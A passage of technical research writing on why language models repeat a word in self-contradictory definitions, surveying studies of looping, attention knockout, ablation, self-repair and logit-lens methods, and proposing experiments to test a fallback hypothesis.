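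$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\, p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The measure is how many of 96 such starts end in a token that the model then repeats forever. Eight of the 17 models had one dominant token of this kind, including all the Pythia models that Vera Zúñiga compared with GPT-Neo, another family of transformers. Both families learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text:

| Model | Starts that end in an endlessly repeated token | Starts that reach the most common endpoint | Most common endpoint |
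| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160m | 43% | 43% | line break |
| GPT-Neo 125m | 5% | 46% | "side" |
| Pythia 410m | 46% | 45% | line break |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 4% | 59% | line break |

The largest GPT-Neo model produced a line break even more often than these Pythia models, but it hardly ever kept repeating it. The same training text apparently led both families towards that token, and something else determined whether they would repeat it. Vera Zúñiga doesn't identify the other factor. Model families can differ in their tokenizers, the order of their training data and many other choices.

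Another comparison used a version of Pythia 410m trained on text with most duplicate documents removed. It got stuck in 43% of starts, about as often as the original. This is weak evidence against the training text playing a role, because the smaller collection ran out before training ended and the model was trained on much of it twice.

The paper acknowledges three limits. It compares finished models, so it can't refute an experiment like Li and colleagues', which changed the training text and observed the result. Pythia was the only family trained on the Pile that showed the pattern, so the comparison can't establish that the difference would hold for other training text. The result also depends on giving the model very little context. When Vera Zúñiga gave six models the last 16 tokens, the measure fell to zero in four, and nine tokens of fixed context could change how a model behaved.

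A definition prompt is longer than nine tokens, so we can't apply these results to "a thing that is not a thing". Watkins's survey allows a more relevant comparison, because GPT-J and Pythia 6.9b are similar in size and both were trained on the Pile. If one produces self-contradictory definitions much more often than the other at comparable distances, the training text alone can't explain the tendency. The fallback hypothesis requires only that the tendency exists, regardless of its origin.

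### When the right step is hard to learn

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and they sometimes get stuck repeating one. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025; ICML 2026), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave several open models problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

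All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, and smaller ones did so more often. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76% of the time, compared with 37% for a model of the same family with 32 billion. Harder problems also led to more loops. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. These results and the lists that ran out of facts are the best behavioural evidence that models repeat more when they can't work out what comes next.

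OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on the outputs of a larger model, QwQ-32B, but it looped in 30% of its responses overall, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that the loops come from errors in what the smaller model learned. In one response, the smaller model had to divide twelve letters into pairs and kept restating that each word is the sorted pair. QwQ-32B made progress when it took over just before the final loop.

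Their explanation is that an easy step can win simply because the right one is hard to identify. Suppose that in the training text the next step makes progress 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. The right way forward differs from case to case, and there are $n$ possibilities. A model that can't tell the cases apart does best in training by dividing the 70% equally:

$$P(\text{return}) = 0.3, \qquad P(\text{each way forward}) = \frac{0.7}{n}$$

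When there are two ways forward, each gets a probability of 35%, and greedy decoding still picks one of them. When there are three, each gets only 23%, so greedy decoding returns to the start every time, even though the training text moved forward in most cases.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer to find its way through a network of nodes. Five paths led out from a junction, and only one reached the goal. The first step was hard to learn because the model had to look ahead to the end of each path. With greedy decoding, it kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction and solved only 5.5% of the puzzles, although guessing a path at random would have solved 20%. Shorter paths made the first step easier to learn, and the loops practically disappeared.

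Loops also formed when there was no hard step to learn. In a second version, the training examples showed random choices among the five paths, with a return to the junction after each wrong one. The model should have given each path a 20% probability, but it ranked some slightly higher, and its top-ranked path stayed the same at 80% of successive visits to the junction. With greedy decoding, it took its top-ranked path almost 12 times on average and solved 44% of the puzzles. With sampling, it solved about 99%, so it had looped under greedy decoding even though it had learned what it needed.

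In one experiment, very little repetitive training text was enough to keep a loop going. When one training example in a thousand moved endlessly between the start and the junction, the model behaved normally at first, but once it had begun to loop, the probability of returning to the start climbed towards 100%. Without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

The hard-step mechanism is the closest published counterpart to the fallback hypothesis. A model that can't recognise the defined word can't tell which condition is right, so it has to divide its probability among many. In the hard-step case, the easy option was returning to the start, which was common in the training examples. But people rarely write "a person who is not a person", so the easy option that keeps its probability here should be a stock phrase. If "member" followed "a person who is not a" 10% of the time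 whatever the defined word, and 100 other nouns shared the remaining 90% equally, each of those nouns would get 0.9% and "member" would be the most likely next word.

For the model to favor repeating the kind-word, copying has to make that word far more probable than it would normally be. Suppose a repeated kind-word would normally have a probability of 0.01%. To match "member" at 10%, it has to become about 1,000 times as probable, which takes a gain of 6.9 logits. "A thing that is not a" has no such stock phrase, so the most probable alternative might have only 1%, and a gain of 4.6 logits would be enough. Niu and colleagues measured average gains between 4.0 and 4.9 logits in Llama-3.1-8B for true sentences and random words. The probabilities in this example are invented and Llama is a different model, but gains of that size would produce the pattern in Pythia 1b's outputs, where "thing"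 repeats and "person" leads to "member".

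## Test one: blocking attention to the earlier word

Schulz's first prediction is that a model will produce a reasonable condition if it can't attend to the kind-word while predicting it. To test this, an experimenter has to remove the attention to "person" and see what the model predicts, because looking at attention weights isn't enough. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites two studies from 2019 that explain why. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that led to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing a word with a lot of attention often changed little, while removing one with hardly any sometimes ruined the output.

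### Removing one connection

Geva and colleagues used attention blocking on factual prompts under the name attention knockout. To stop position $i$ from attending to position $b$, the experimenter changes one score before the softmax:

$$s_{ib} = -\infty$$

Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, position $b$ gets no weight and the head copies nothing from it. As *Back to the Question* (2026) notes, the model's parameters and its other attention connections stay in place. But the remaining weights still have to sum to one, so they all grow by the same factor. With primes for the values after blocking:

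$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ib}}, \qquad \text{head}'_i = \frac{\text{head}_i - a_{ib}\,v_b W_O}{1-a_{ib}}$$

Suppose a head at the final position gives "person" a score of 2 and gives the non-token and the opening token 0 each. The weights are about 79% for "person" and 11% for each of the others. Blocking "person" raises the other two to 50% each, so whatever the head copies from the non-token becomes 4.7 times as large. The same block disturbs this head far less when the fact is present. If "civilian" replaces the non-token and scores 4, blocking "person" raises the weight on "civilian" only from 87% to 98%.

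A gentler version sets the weight on "person" to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. If the two versions produce different words, the enlarged weights in the first version are affecting the answer.

### Removing a whole head

Blocking attention to the earlier word removes only that word as a source and leaves the head running. Ablation replaces the head's entire output, so it also removes whatever the head was copying from "civilian" or "not". Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output on other text, and resample ablation with its output on a different prompt.

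Blocking attention to the earlier word in every head also stops copy-suppression heads from lowering the score of "person". Running GPT-2-small again with L10H7 and L11H10 unblocked would show how much those two heads matter.

### The test on "a person who is not a"

The prompt is "A typical definition of '[vector]' would be 'a person who is not a", where the vector is one for which the model normally writes "person". The basic test blocks attention from the final position, the second "a" of the definition, to "person" in every head of every layer. The experimenter then compares the scores of "person", "member", "soldier" and a fixed list of other nouns for people with their scores before the block.

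Blocking attention in only some layers would help locate the effect. Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) blocks a single layer at a time, then all layers from the first up to a chosen one, then all layers from a chosen one to the last. The position it blocks holds a trained vector that represents a whole passage and doesn't correspond to any word. This vector drew 20% to 60% of the attention in some middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which shows that vectors outside the vocabulary can attract attention. A non-token embedding is random rather than trained, so it may not behave the same way.

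The test needs two controls. The first is the same prompt with "civilian", where blocking attention to "person" should leave "soldier" much more likely than "person". "Soldier" may become slightly less likely even if Schulz is right, because "person" is also evidence that the missing noun refers to a human being.

The second control blocks an unrelated word, such as "would", in the same heads and layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) makes a similar comparison between different kinds of connection, because blocking changes the computation rather than the input. The unrelated word should normally receive about as much attention as "person", because blocking a word that receives little attention barely changes the other weights. If blocking "would" also stops the repetition, the model may just be sensitive to interference.

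### What each outcome would show

These are the main possibilities for the prompt with a non-token:

| Next word after blocking "person" | What it suggests | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "person" | The word's identity came by another route, or the prediction never depended on it | Stop the words after "person" from attending to it too |
| "member" or "librarian" | The repetition depended on attention to "person" | Remove the fact from a prompt with a real word |
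| "human" or "individual" | The meaning of "person" may have come through without the word itself | Stop the words after "person" from attending to it too |
| "and" or another word that doesn't fit | Blocking damaged the prediction | Compare with blocking "would" |

Schulz said that if the model still predicted "person", that would mean it had derived the definition from the synthetic token alone. The basic test can't establish this, because "who", "is", "not" and the final "a" all come after "person", and the first three can still attend to it and pass information on. The experimenter has to stop all four from attending to "person" in every layer. The word's identity then can't affect the prediction, so the model would give the same answer if the word were "machine".

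If "person" is still the model's top prediction under this wider block, copying from the definition isn't the reason. The frame alone could be enough to produce it, since "who" refers to a human being and "person" is a common noun for one. The non-token could also be responsible. The experimenter could distinguish these explanations by trying many vectors under the wider block. If the model writes "person" after nearly all of them, it is responding to the frame. If it writes "person" after some and "member" after others, the vector matters, as Schulz allowed.

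The "human" row could involve a separate kind of copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes between attention heads that copy tokens and heads that copy word meanings. Blocking attention to "person" stops both kinds from reading that word directly, but a head could still pick up the word's meaning from "who". For Schulz's purposes, "a person who is not a human" would count as another contradiction.

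One limitation of blocking appears in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies the method to Mamba, a different type of language model. Blocking identifies which connections matter but not what information passes through them. A head attending to "person" might copy that word, or it might only signal that the next word should be a noun for a human being. In the second case, blocking should lower the model's scores for "teacher" and "doctor" about as much as its score for "person". Only a larger drop for "person" would indicate that the head copies the word itself.

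### Telling a fallback from a typical answer

If blocking attention to the earlier "person" makes that word less likely and "member" becomes the top answer, the result fits Schulz's explanation that "person" was ahead because the fact was missing. It also fits any account in which "member" is the typical answer and copying had pushed "person" just above it, whether or not a fact was missing.

The "civilian" prompt can test that claim, because an experimenter can take the fact away without using a strange vector. The final position simply loses access to "civilian". Together with the block on "person", this gives four runs:

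| Words the final position can't attend to | If a missing fact leads to repetition | If a missing fact leads to the typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | "soldier" | "soldier" |
| "person" | "soldier" | "soldier" |
| "civilian" | "person" | "member" |
| Both | "member" or "librarian" | "member" |

The third row separates the accounts. Since "member" is also a correct start for a definition of "civilian", the experimenter must first check that the fact is gone. Geva and colleagues found that attention sometimes extracted the answer even when they blocked the subject, so some runs will retain it. If the fact is gone, "soldier" should no longer lead nouns such as "teacher". If it still leads, the closing quotation mark or another later token may be passing on what "civilian" means, and the block has to include those tokens too.

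The empty-string result suggests that "member" will be the top prediction in the third row, since Pythia 2.8b predicted "member" when it had no word to look up. If blocking attention to "civilian" also produces "member", while certain random vectors produce "person" in the same model, those vectors must be doing more than failing to supply a fact.

One real word is weak evidence for this. "Amateur" ("a person who is not a professional") and "foreigner" ("a person who is not a citizen") fit the same frame but have different correct answers. If repetition is a fallback, the model should produce "person" for all three words when the final position can't attend to the word being defined.

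It would also help to measure how much copying contributes in each prompt. Let $z$ be the logit of "person" minus the average logit of the other nouns on the list. Then

$$C = z_{\text{open}} - z_{\text{blocked}}$$

is the amount by which blocking lowers "person" relative to them. In the simplest version of Schulz's account, $C$ is about the same for "civilian" and for the non-token, and only the competition differs. If $C$ were 3 with "civilian" and 6 with the non-token, the missing word would also be strengthening the copying, perhaps because heads that no longer find a match shift their attention to "person".

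### Blocking attention in induction heads

Nobody appears to have run this test on a definition. The closest published experiment is in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), which compared blocking with ablation in the same heads. The task, as in the experiment by Doan and colleagues, was to label letter sequences "Foo" or "Bar" after seeing some examples. The models were Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

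The researchers selected the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama. To ablate these heads, they replaced each one's output with its average over 500 samples of ordinary English. To block attention, they stopped each token in these heads from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. At the last colon, where the label belongs, the heads could no longer attend to the earlier labels, because those had also followed colons. This closely resembles stopping the final "a" from attending to "person", which followed another "a".

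With ten examples, the models labelled this percentage of sequences correctly, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Ablate 1% of heads, highest-scoring | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Block the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| Ablate 1% of heads, random | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Ablate 3% of heads, highest-scoring | 51.5 | 72.5 |
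| Block the induction pattern in those heads | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Ablate 3% of heads, random | 79.7 | 84.1 |

In Llama, blocking did most of the damage that ablation did, so most of these heads' contribution to the task depends on attending to those particular tokens. In InternLM, blocking did more damage than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on their usual attention pattern. Another likely reason is that blocking increases the head's attention weights on other tokens, so it outputs information from the wrong tokens, while an ablated head outputs only its average.

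The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, which makes them a good control for ablation. The blocking test had no matching control, such as stopping the same heads from attending to unrelated tokens, so part of the drop could come from disrupting the heads' attention in general.

Given this result, blocking attention to "person" would probably remove the support the word gets from induction. The result doesn't show which word would replace it, because Crosbie and Shutova compared only the scores of the permitted labels. Those labels were also all in the prompt already, so copying one was the right approach. A useful test on a definition prompt would block attention to "person" first in the induction heads alone and then in all heads. If the repetition stops only when all heads are blocked, the boost comes mainly from heads other than the induction heads. These may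 be the heads behind entrainment, since Niu and colleagues could remove nearly all of a distractor's boost by switching off 36 heads.

### More repetition without induction heads

An independent experiment with GPT-2-small, described in a LessWrong post, seems to show the opposite. Given "The capital of India is", the model's first choice for the next word was "home", but ablating its induction heads changed that to "India". The experimenter then tested whether this pattern was general by counting repeated tokens within windows of 20 tokens.

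Ablating the top six induction heads raised this local repetition rate by 0.31 on average, while ablating randomly chosen other heads lowered it by 0.02. Removing a single head usually made no significant difference. The rate peaked with about four heads removed and then fell. The post's explanation is that the output became too random to contain repetition. The increase was smaller in GPT-2 Medium but still significant.

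The post's explanation is that induction heads help the model generalise as well as continue repeated sequences, and that without them its output resembles that of older language models, which occasionally got stuck repeating themselves. The experimenter also looked at entropy as a possible cause. Removing single heads lowered it, but removing the group raised it slightly, so the extra repetition can't simply come from the model becoming more certain.

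The measure counts every repeated token, and words such as "the" and "of" easily occur twice within 20 tokens. A damaged model could therefore score higher just by using common words more often, without copying anything from the prompt. The "India" example looks more like real copying, but it is only one prompt.

That example is still useful for the fallback hypothesis. "Is" hasn't appeared before in the prompt, so one-token induction doesn't support "India". The model repeated "India" even with its induction heads removed, so a word can evidently come back without them. The example also fits the broader idea that a cruder mechanism takes over when a more capable one stops working. But the result doesn't test Schulz's explanation, because the failure here came from removing heads, not from a missing fact as in his case.

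This is also compatible with Şahin and colleagues' finding that training against induction makes models worse at repetition. A stricter version of their method, which excluded 52.5% of the tokens from training, lowered performance on repeated random sequences by 89%. Continuing a long random sequence requires the exact next token each time, which induction supplies, whereas repeating "India" only requires a preference for a word already in the context.

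So in the definition test, ablating the induction heads might make the model more likely to output "person", while blocking attention to the earlier "person" might make it less likely to. We would need to block attention to find out whether the model got the word from its earlier position.

### Information that has already moved on

In practice, blocking direct attention to a word can leave much of its influence intact, because its content also travels through later words. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) measured this in models that answer questions about images. It blocked the final position from attending to any word of the question in any layer. With the question placed after the image, accuracy on 250 yes/no items fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The paper's explanation is that punctuation and the words of the answer instruction had already taken up the question's content, and the final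 position could still attend to those. The drop therefore measures what the direct connection adds to the indirect ones, not the question's full contribution.

In the definition, "who" immediately follows "person" and may pick up most of the relevant information from it within a few layers. The wider block stops that information from passing through "who", but it interferes with more of the sentence. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* found that blocking the intermediate tokens as well gave a less clean result. Widening the block in steps is a sensible compromise. *Back to the Question* does something similar with images that contain distracting objects, starting with the final position alone and then extending the block to every position outside the distractor.

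### When other components make up for the loss

A second problem is self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the right answer's logit more than it had before. Late MLPs that normally lowered the leading word's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

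Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied enormously between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Layer normalisation alone restored around 30% of a head's direct effect, because removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, and layer normalisation then scales up what remains.

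Copying heads are a well-known example of heads with backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) return to the sentences about John and Mary, where GPT-2-small has to choose the right name. Removing the three main copying heads changes that name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues first remove the main heads, then look for heads whose removal now matters much more than it did before.

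Researchers disagree about whether these components really react to the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were opposing the signal all along, and that ablation only gives them less to oppose. In four models that judged statements true or false, they varied a key signal gradually instead of deleting it. A later unit's contribution $E$ followed

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

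where $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the wrong one. A negative $\gamma$ means the unit counteracts the signal. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2-small on the task with John and Mary. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven counteracted the signal. They conclude that the backup effect there was also a release of opposition already present, although three of the heads didn't fit the rule. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia 410m. As ten retrieval heads disappeared one by one, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression faded almost to nothing.

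Blocking every head's attention to "person" avoids part of this problem, since a backup head can't copy from a position it can't attend to. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. But late MLPs that lower the leading word's logit could still lower that of "person" less once copying no longer raises it. The logit would then fall by less than copying had contributed, and $C$ would be too small.

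Blocking a single layer is riskier, at least in some models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. The next layer adjusts the reversal to the strength of what it receives, so if a block makes one layer write less about "person", the next will probably cancel less, which hides some of the effect. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so GPT-2-small is a convenient model for the first attempt.

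### Inputs unlike any in training

Interventions can put a model into internal states that no text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that it may then behave erratically. Their results varied with the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia 160m had the largest direct effect, the final normalisation enlarged the rest of the stream 100% of the time under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation.

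A non-token embedding is already unlike anything in training, and blocking adds a second disturbance. If the model then writes "librarian", copying may have stopped, or the two disturbances together may have upset the prediction in another way. To help tell these apart, the experimenter can weaken the connection in steps, subtracting 1, then 2, then 4 from the score of "person" instead of setting it to minus infinity. In the earlier non-token example, this would lower the weight on "person" from 79% to 58%, 33% and 6%. If copying causes the repetition, the lead of "person" should shrink roughly in step with its weight. If the lead hardly changes until the connection is almost gone and then collapses, that would look more like a breakdown in the prediction.

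## Test two: at which layer the repeated word is chosen

Schulz's other two predictions are that the model will settle on the kind-word at a relatively early layer with a non-token embedding, and at a later one with a real word. Testing them requires a way to read the model's prediction after each layer and a numerical definition of "settle".

### The logit lens

A transformer normally scores its vocabulary once, after the last layer. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same scoring step to GPT-2 after every layer and called this the logit lens. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the final position after layer $\ell$, and $u_w$ is the output vector of token $w$, the lens gives the score

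$$z_w^{(\ell)} = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell) \cdot u_w$$

Each layer only adds to the stream, so this is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2 the results were surprisingly readable. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, but later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses. For example, the early guesses after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive".

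Barez and colleagues illustrate the method with the sequence A B C A B, which a model can continue with C by induction. In a twelve-layer model, C might enter the lens's top 20 at layer 6 but rank first only at the final layer. The ranking of "person" after "a person who is not a" could change in a similar way.

The lens shows only information that already points towards an output word. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a word ranked first at layer 10 may rank lower in later layers, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. A low rank for "soldier" halfway through the network therefore doesn't prove that the model has failed to retrieve the meaning of "civilian".

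### Why early layers are hard to read

The logit lens barely works in some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. At most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160m and Pythia 12b differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token at more than half the layers was often the token at the position being read, which would be "a" on the definition prompt.

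They give two reasons. Later layers may add much the same vector whatever the prompt is, and the lens leaves it out. Layers also store similar information in different directions, so the final scoring step can misread a vector from layer 5. Their tuned lens corrects for both before it scores the vocabulary:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers usually add, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts between directions. Training adjusts both, separately for each layer, to make the lens's predictions on ordinary text as close as possible to the model's final ones. The model doesn't change. In Pythia 410m, the directions that most affected the lens's output at layer 18 also tended to be the ones that most affected the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

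The choice of lens can change how early a process appears to happen. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst", and switching to the tuned lens made the process visible six layers earlier. But the tuned lens can also show a word too early. It is trained to guess the final output, so it may rank "person" first when the stream contains only clues that "person" is likely, such as the need for a noun for a human being.

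Non-token embeddings are a further problem because the tuned lens learns its corrections from ordinary text. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model, which also don't correspond to words. The tuned lens made them more interpretable in only one of four model combinations, by 1.8 percentage points, and did worse than the logit lens in the other three. This is less of a problem for the definition test because the lens reads the final "a", an ordinary token. But heads may have copied part of the random vector to that position, so an experimenter should check that, in the last few layers, the lens matches the model's real output just as closely with the non-token as with "civilian".

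A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a change at one layer usually affects the final vector. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication of the Anthropic work behind it, provides ready-made versions for two chat models. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did badly on that model. Its apparent success at early layers came from predicting commas, spaces and similar filler, and only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts. A lens can therefore score well by always guessing common tokens. Even after tuning, the Jacobian lens ranked the target tokens roughly 100 times lower than the plain logit lens did, so the simplest lens may be good enough for GPT-2.

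### Three ways to date a choice

Belrose and colleagues define a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. Hu (2026) calls much the same idea the "settling layer" in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) mainly record the first layer at which the eventual output reaches a given rank, even if it later drops. A third option is to find the layer at which a word has half of its final lead.

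These definitions can disagree badly. Here is an invented trace from a ten-layer model that ends on "person". The last column is the logit of "person" minus that of its strongest rival:

| Layer | Top word | Lead of "person" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "the" | −4.0 |
| 2 | "the" | −2.0 |
| 3 | "person" | 0.3 |
| 4 | "person" | 0.5 |
| 5 | "member" | −0.4 |
| 6 | "member" | −0.6 |
| 7 | "person" | 0.2 |
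| 8 | "person" | 0.8 |
| 9 | "person" | 2.4 |
| 10 | "person" | 3.0 |

"Person" first ranks highest at layer 3, stays highest from layer 7, and reaches half of its final lead at layer 9. Someone who defined when a word counts as chosen only after seeing the trace could call the choice early or late.

"Stays on top" is closest to what Schulz seems to mean by settling, but it is sensitive to small changes. If "member" were ahead by 0.01 at layer 9, the settling layer would move from 7 to 10, even though the model's computation would hardly have changed. It makes sense to fix the definition in advance and publish the leads with it.

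An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests a way to find, without a lens, the layer at which a model chooses the repeated word. They gave Pythia 6.9b a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, and replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a different task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter if they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it beyond a certain layer.

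The same transplant would work on definitions. An experimenter would take the vector at the final "a" from the non-token prompt after layer $\ell$ and insert it at the same place in the "civilian" prompt. The remaining layers can still attend to "civilian". If the model then gives "soldier" a higher probability than "person", the fact could still change the answer after layer $\ell$. If "person" remains more probable, it was too late. This test finds the last layer after which the fact can still change the answer, but "person" could have become the more probable word much earlier.

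### What early layers predict

The best evidence for an early, crude guess comes from Gupta and colleagues, who applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9b, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine". With little information about the context, a common token is the safest guess.

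That resembles Schulz's account, in which simple patterns come first and better information later replaces them. But the ten most common tokens are mostly function words and punctuation, and "person" is not one of them. When the output was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top-ranked token around layer 5 on average in both Pythia 6.9b and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. When the output was a noun, verb or adjective, this happened closer to layer 20. One-token answers to factual questions first ranked top around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama.

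By these figures, "relatively early" could mean early for a noun. If "person" became the top prediction after a non-token at layer 8 of Pythia 6.9b, that would be early, whereas layer 20 would be ordinary.

In the early layers of the same models, however, the logit lens shows mostly rare tokens, while the tuned lens shows common ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the logit lens, and they tested whether the tuned lens was creating the common guesses. They retrained it with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still dominated the early layers. This is decent evidence, but a lens trained to match the final output should also favor common tokens when it finds little useful information in the stream. The early "guess" might partly reflect missing information, rather than a prediction that later layers have to overturn.

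Hu found that the predicted token settles in the late layers of most of the six open models tested, as one would expect if later layers usually replace early predictions. Most of these models had gone through chat or reasoning training, unlike those in Watkins's survey.

Schulz also argues that transformers learn repetition very quickly, and some evidence links early learning with early layers. For multiple-choice questions in Pythia 12b, Belrose and colleagues compared the training step at which each answer became fixed with the layer at which it became fixed in the finished model. The rank correlations were positive on all eleven tasks they list, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. This compares easy questions with hard ones, so it doesn't show that a whole mechanism such as copying acts in early layers just because models learn it early.

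The evidence is mixed on the more relevant question of whether a model settles on a word at an earlier layer when it lacks the fact. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) found that, in three models that describe images, truthful words gathered support earlier than invented ones, mainly between layers 20 and 30. This is the opposite of what Schulz would predict. Gupta and colleagues found a hint in the other direction. When models answered factual questions correctly, the first token of a longer answer took more layers than a one-token answer, but this difference disappeared when they answered wrongly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that recalling a wrong fact takes less work, but neither their result nor the one from image-describing models involves a repeated word.

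### Where copying happens

If "person" is a copy, it can't appear in a layer before the components that copy it. An induction head can't be in the first layer because it needs a previous-token head in an earlier one, and most of the known copying components are well past the first layer.

*interpreting GPT* gives a simple example from the largest GPT-2. The prompt contains a statement that when people say "plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, then breaks off after a second "when people say". The post reports that the model correctly predicted "plasma", but that the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the preceding words were an exact repeat. In a text that looped repeatedly, the predictions in the lower half of the network showed no sign of the loop.

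In GPT-2-small, whose last layer is layer 11, the three heads that copy the name in the sentences about John and Mary are in layers 9 and 10. Some copying must happen earlier, because the copy-suppression head in layer 10 responds to words that earlier layers already predict. In Pythia 1.4b, which has 24 layers, Mahaut and Franzon found heads that favour loops in layers 4, 8, 9 and 10. The repetition neurons that Doan and colleagues studied in Llama-3.1-8B are concentrated near the output.

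So copying seems to happen mostly in the middle and late layers, and a literal reading of "relatively early" looks doubtful. Schulz could still be right in the weaker sense that copying comes before recall in the same model, because recall is also fairly late. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, information from the subject reached the final position in the later layers. These examples come from too many different models to settle whether copying comes first.

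"Plasma" is also a rare word, so GPT-2 had little reason to guess it without copying. "Person" is a common noun for a human being, so it could lead early without copying. To test whether it was copied, an experimenter could change the prompt to "a plumber who is not a" and read the layers again. If "person" still leads early, even though it is no longer in the prompt, its early lead in the original was probably a guess. If "plumber" leads instead, the model is copying.

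### When copying replaces a better answer

In Schulz's account, repetition comes first and recall then overrides it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt found the reverse order in a different task in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, with either correct labels or consistently wrong ones, and then used the logit lens to read the answer to a new question.

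In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, whether the examples were correct made little difference to accuracy in the early layers. On all but two of the datasets, the accuracies split between layers 13 and 14, continuing to rise with correct examples and falling with wrong ones. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking.

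They then removed parts of the layers after 16 to see which were responsible. These are GPT-J's average accuracies over 14 datasets:

| What they removed after layer 16 | Wrong examples | Correct examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Almost the whole effect came from attention. In a toy version of the task that labeled vegetables "sport", some late heads at "beet" attended to the "sport" labels of earlier vegetables and copied them. Five such heads raised the wrong label by an average of 6.5 logits more than the right one. Removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples across all 14 datasets, although Halawi and colleagues had picked the heads using only the toy task.

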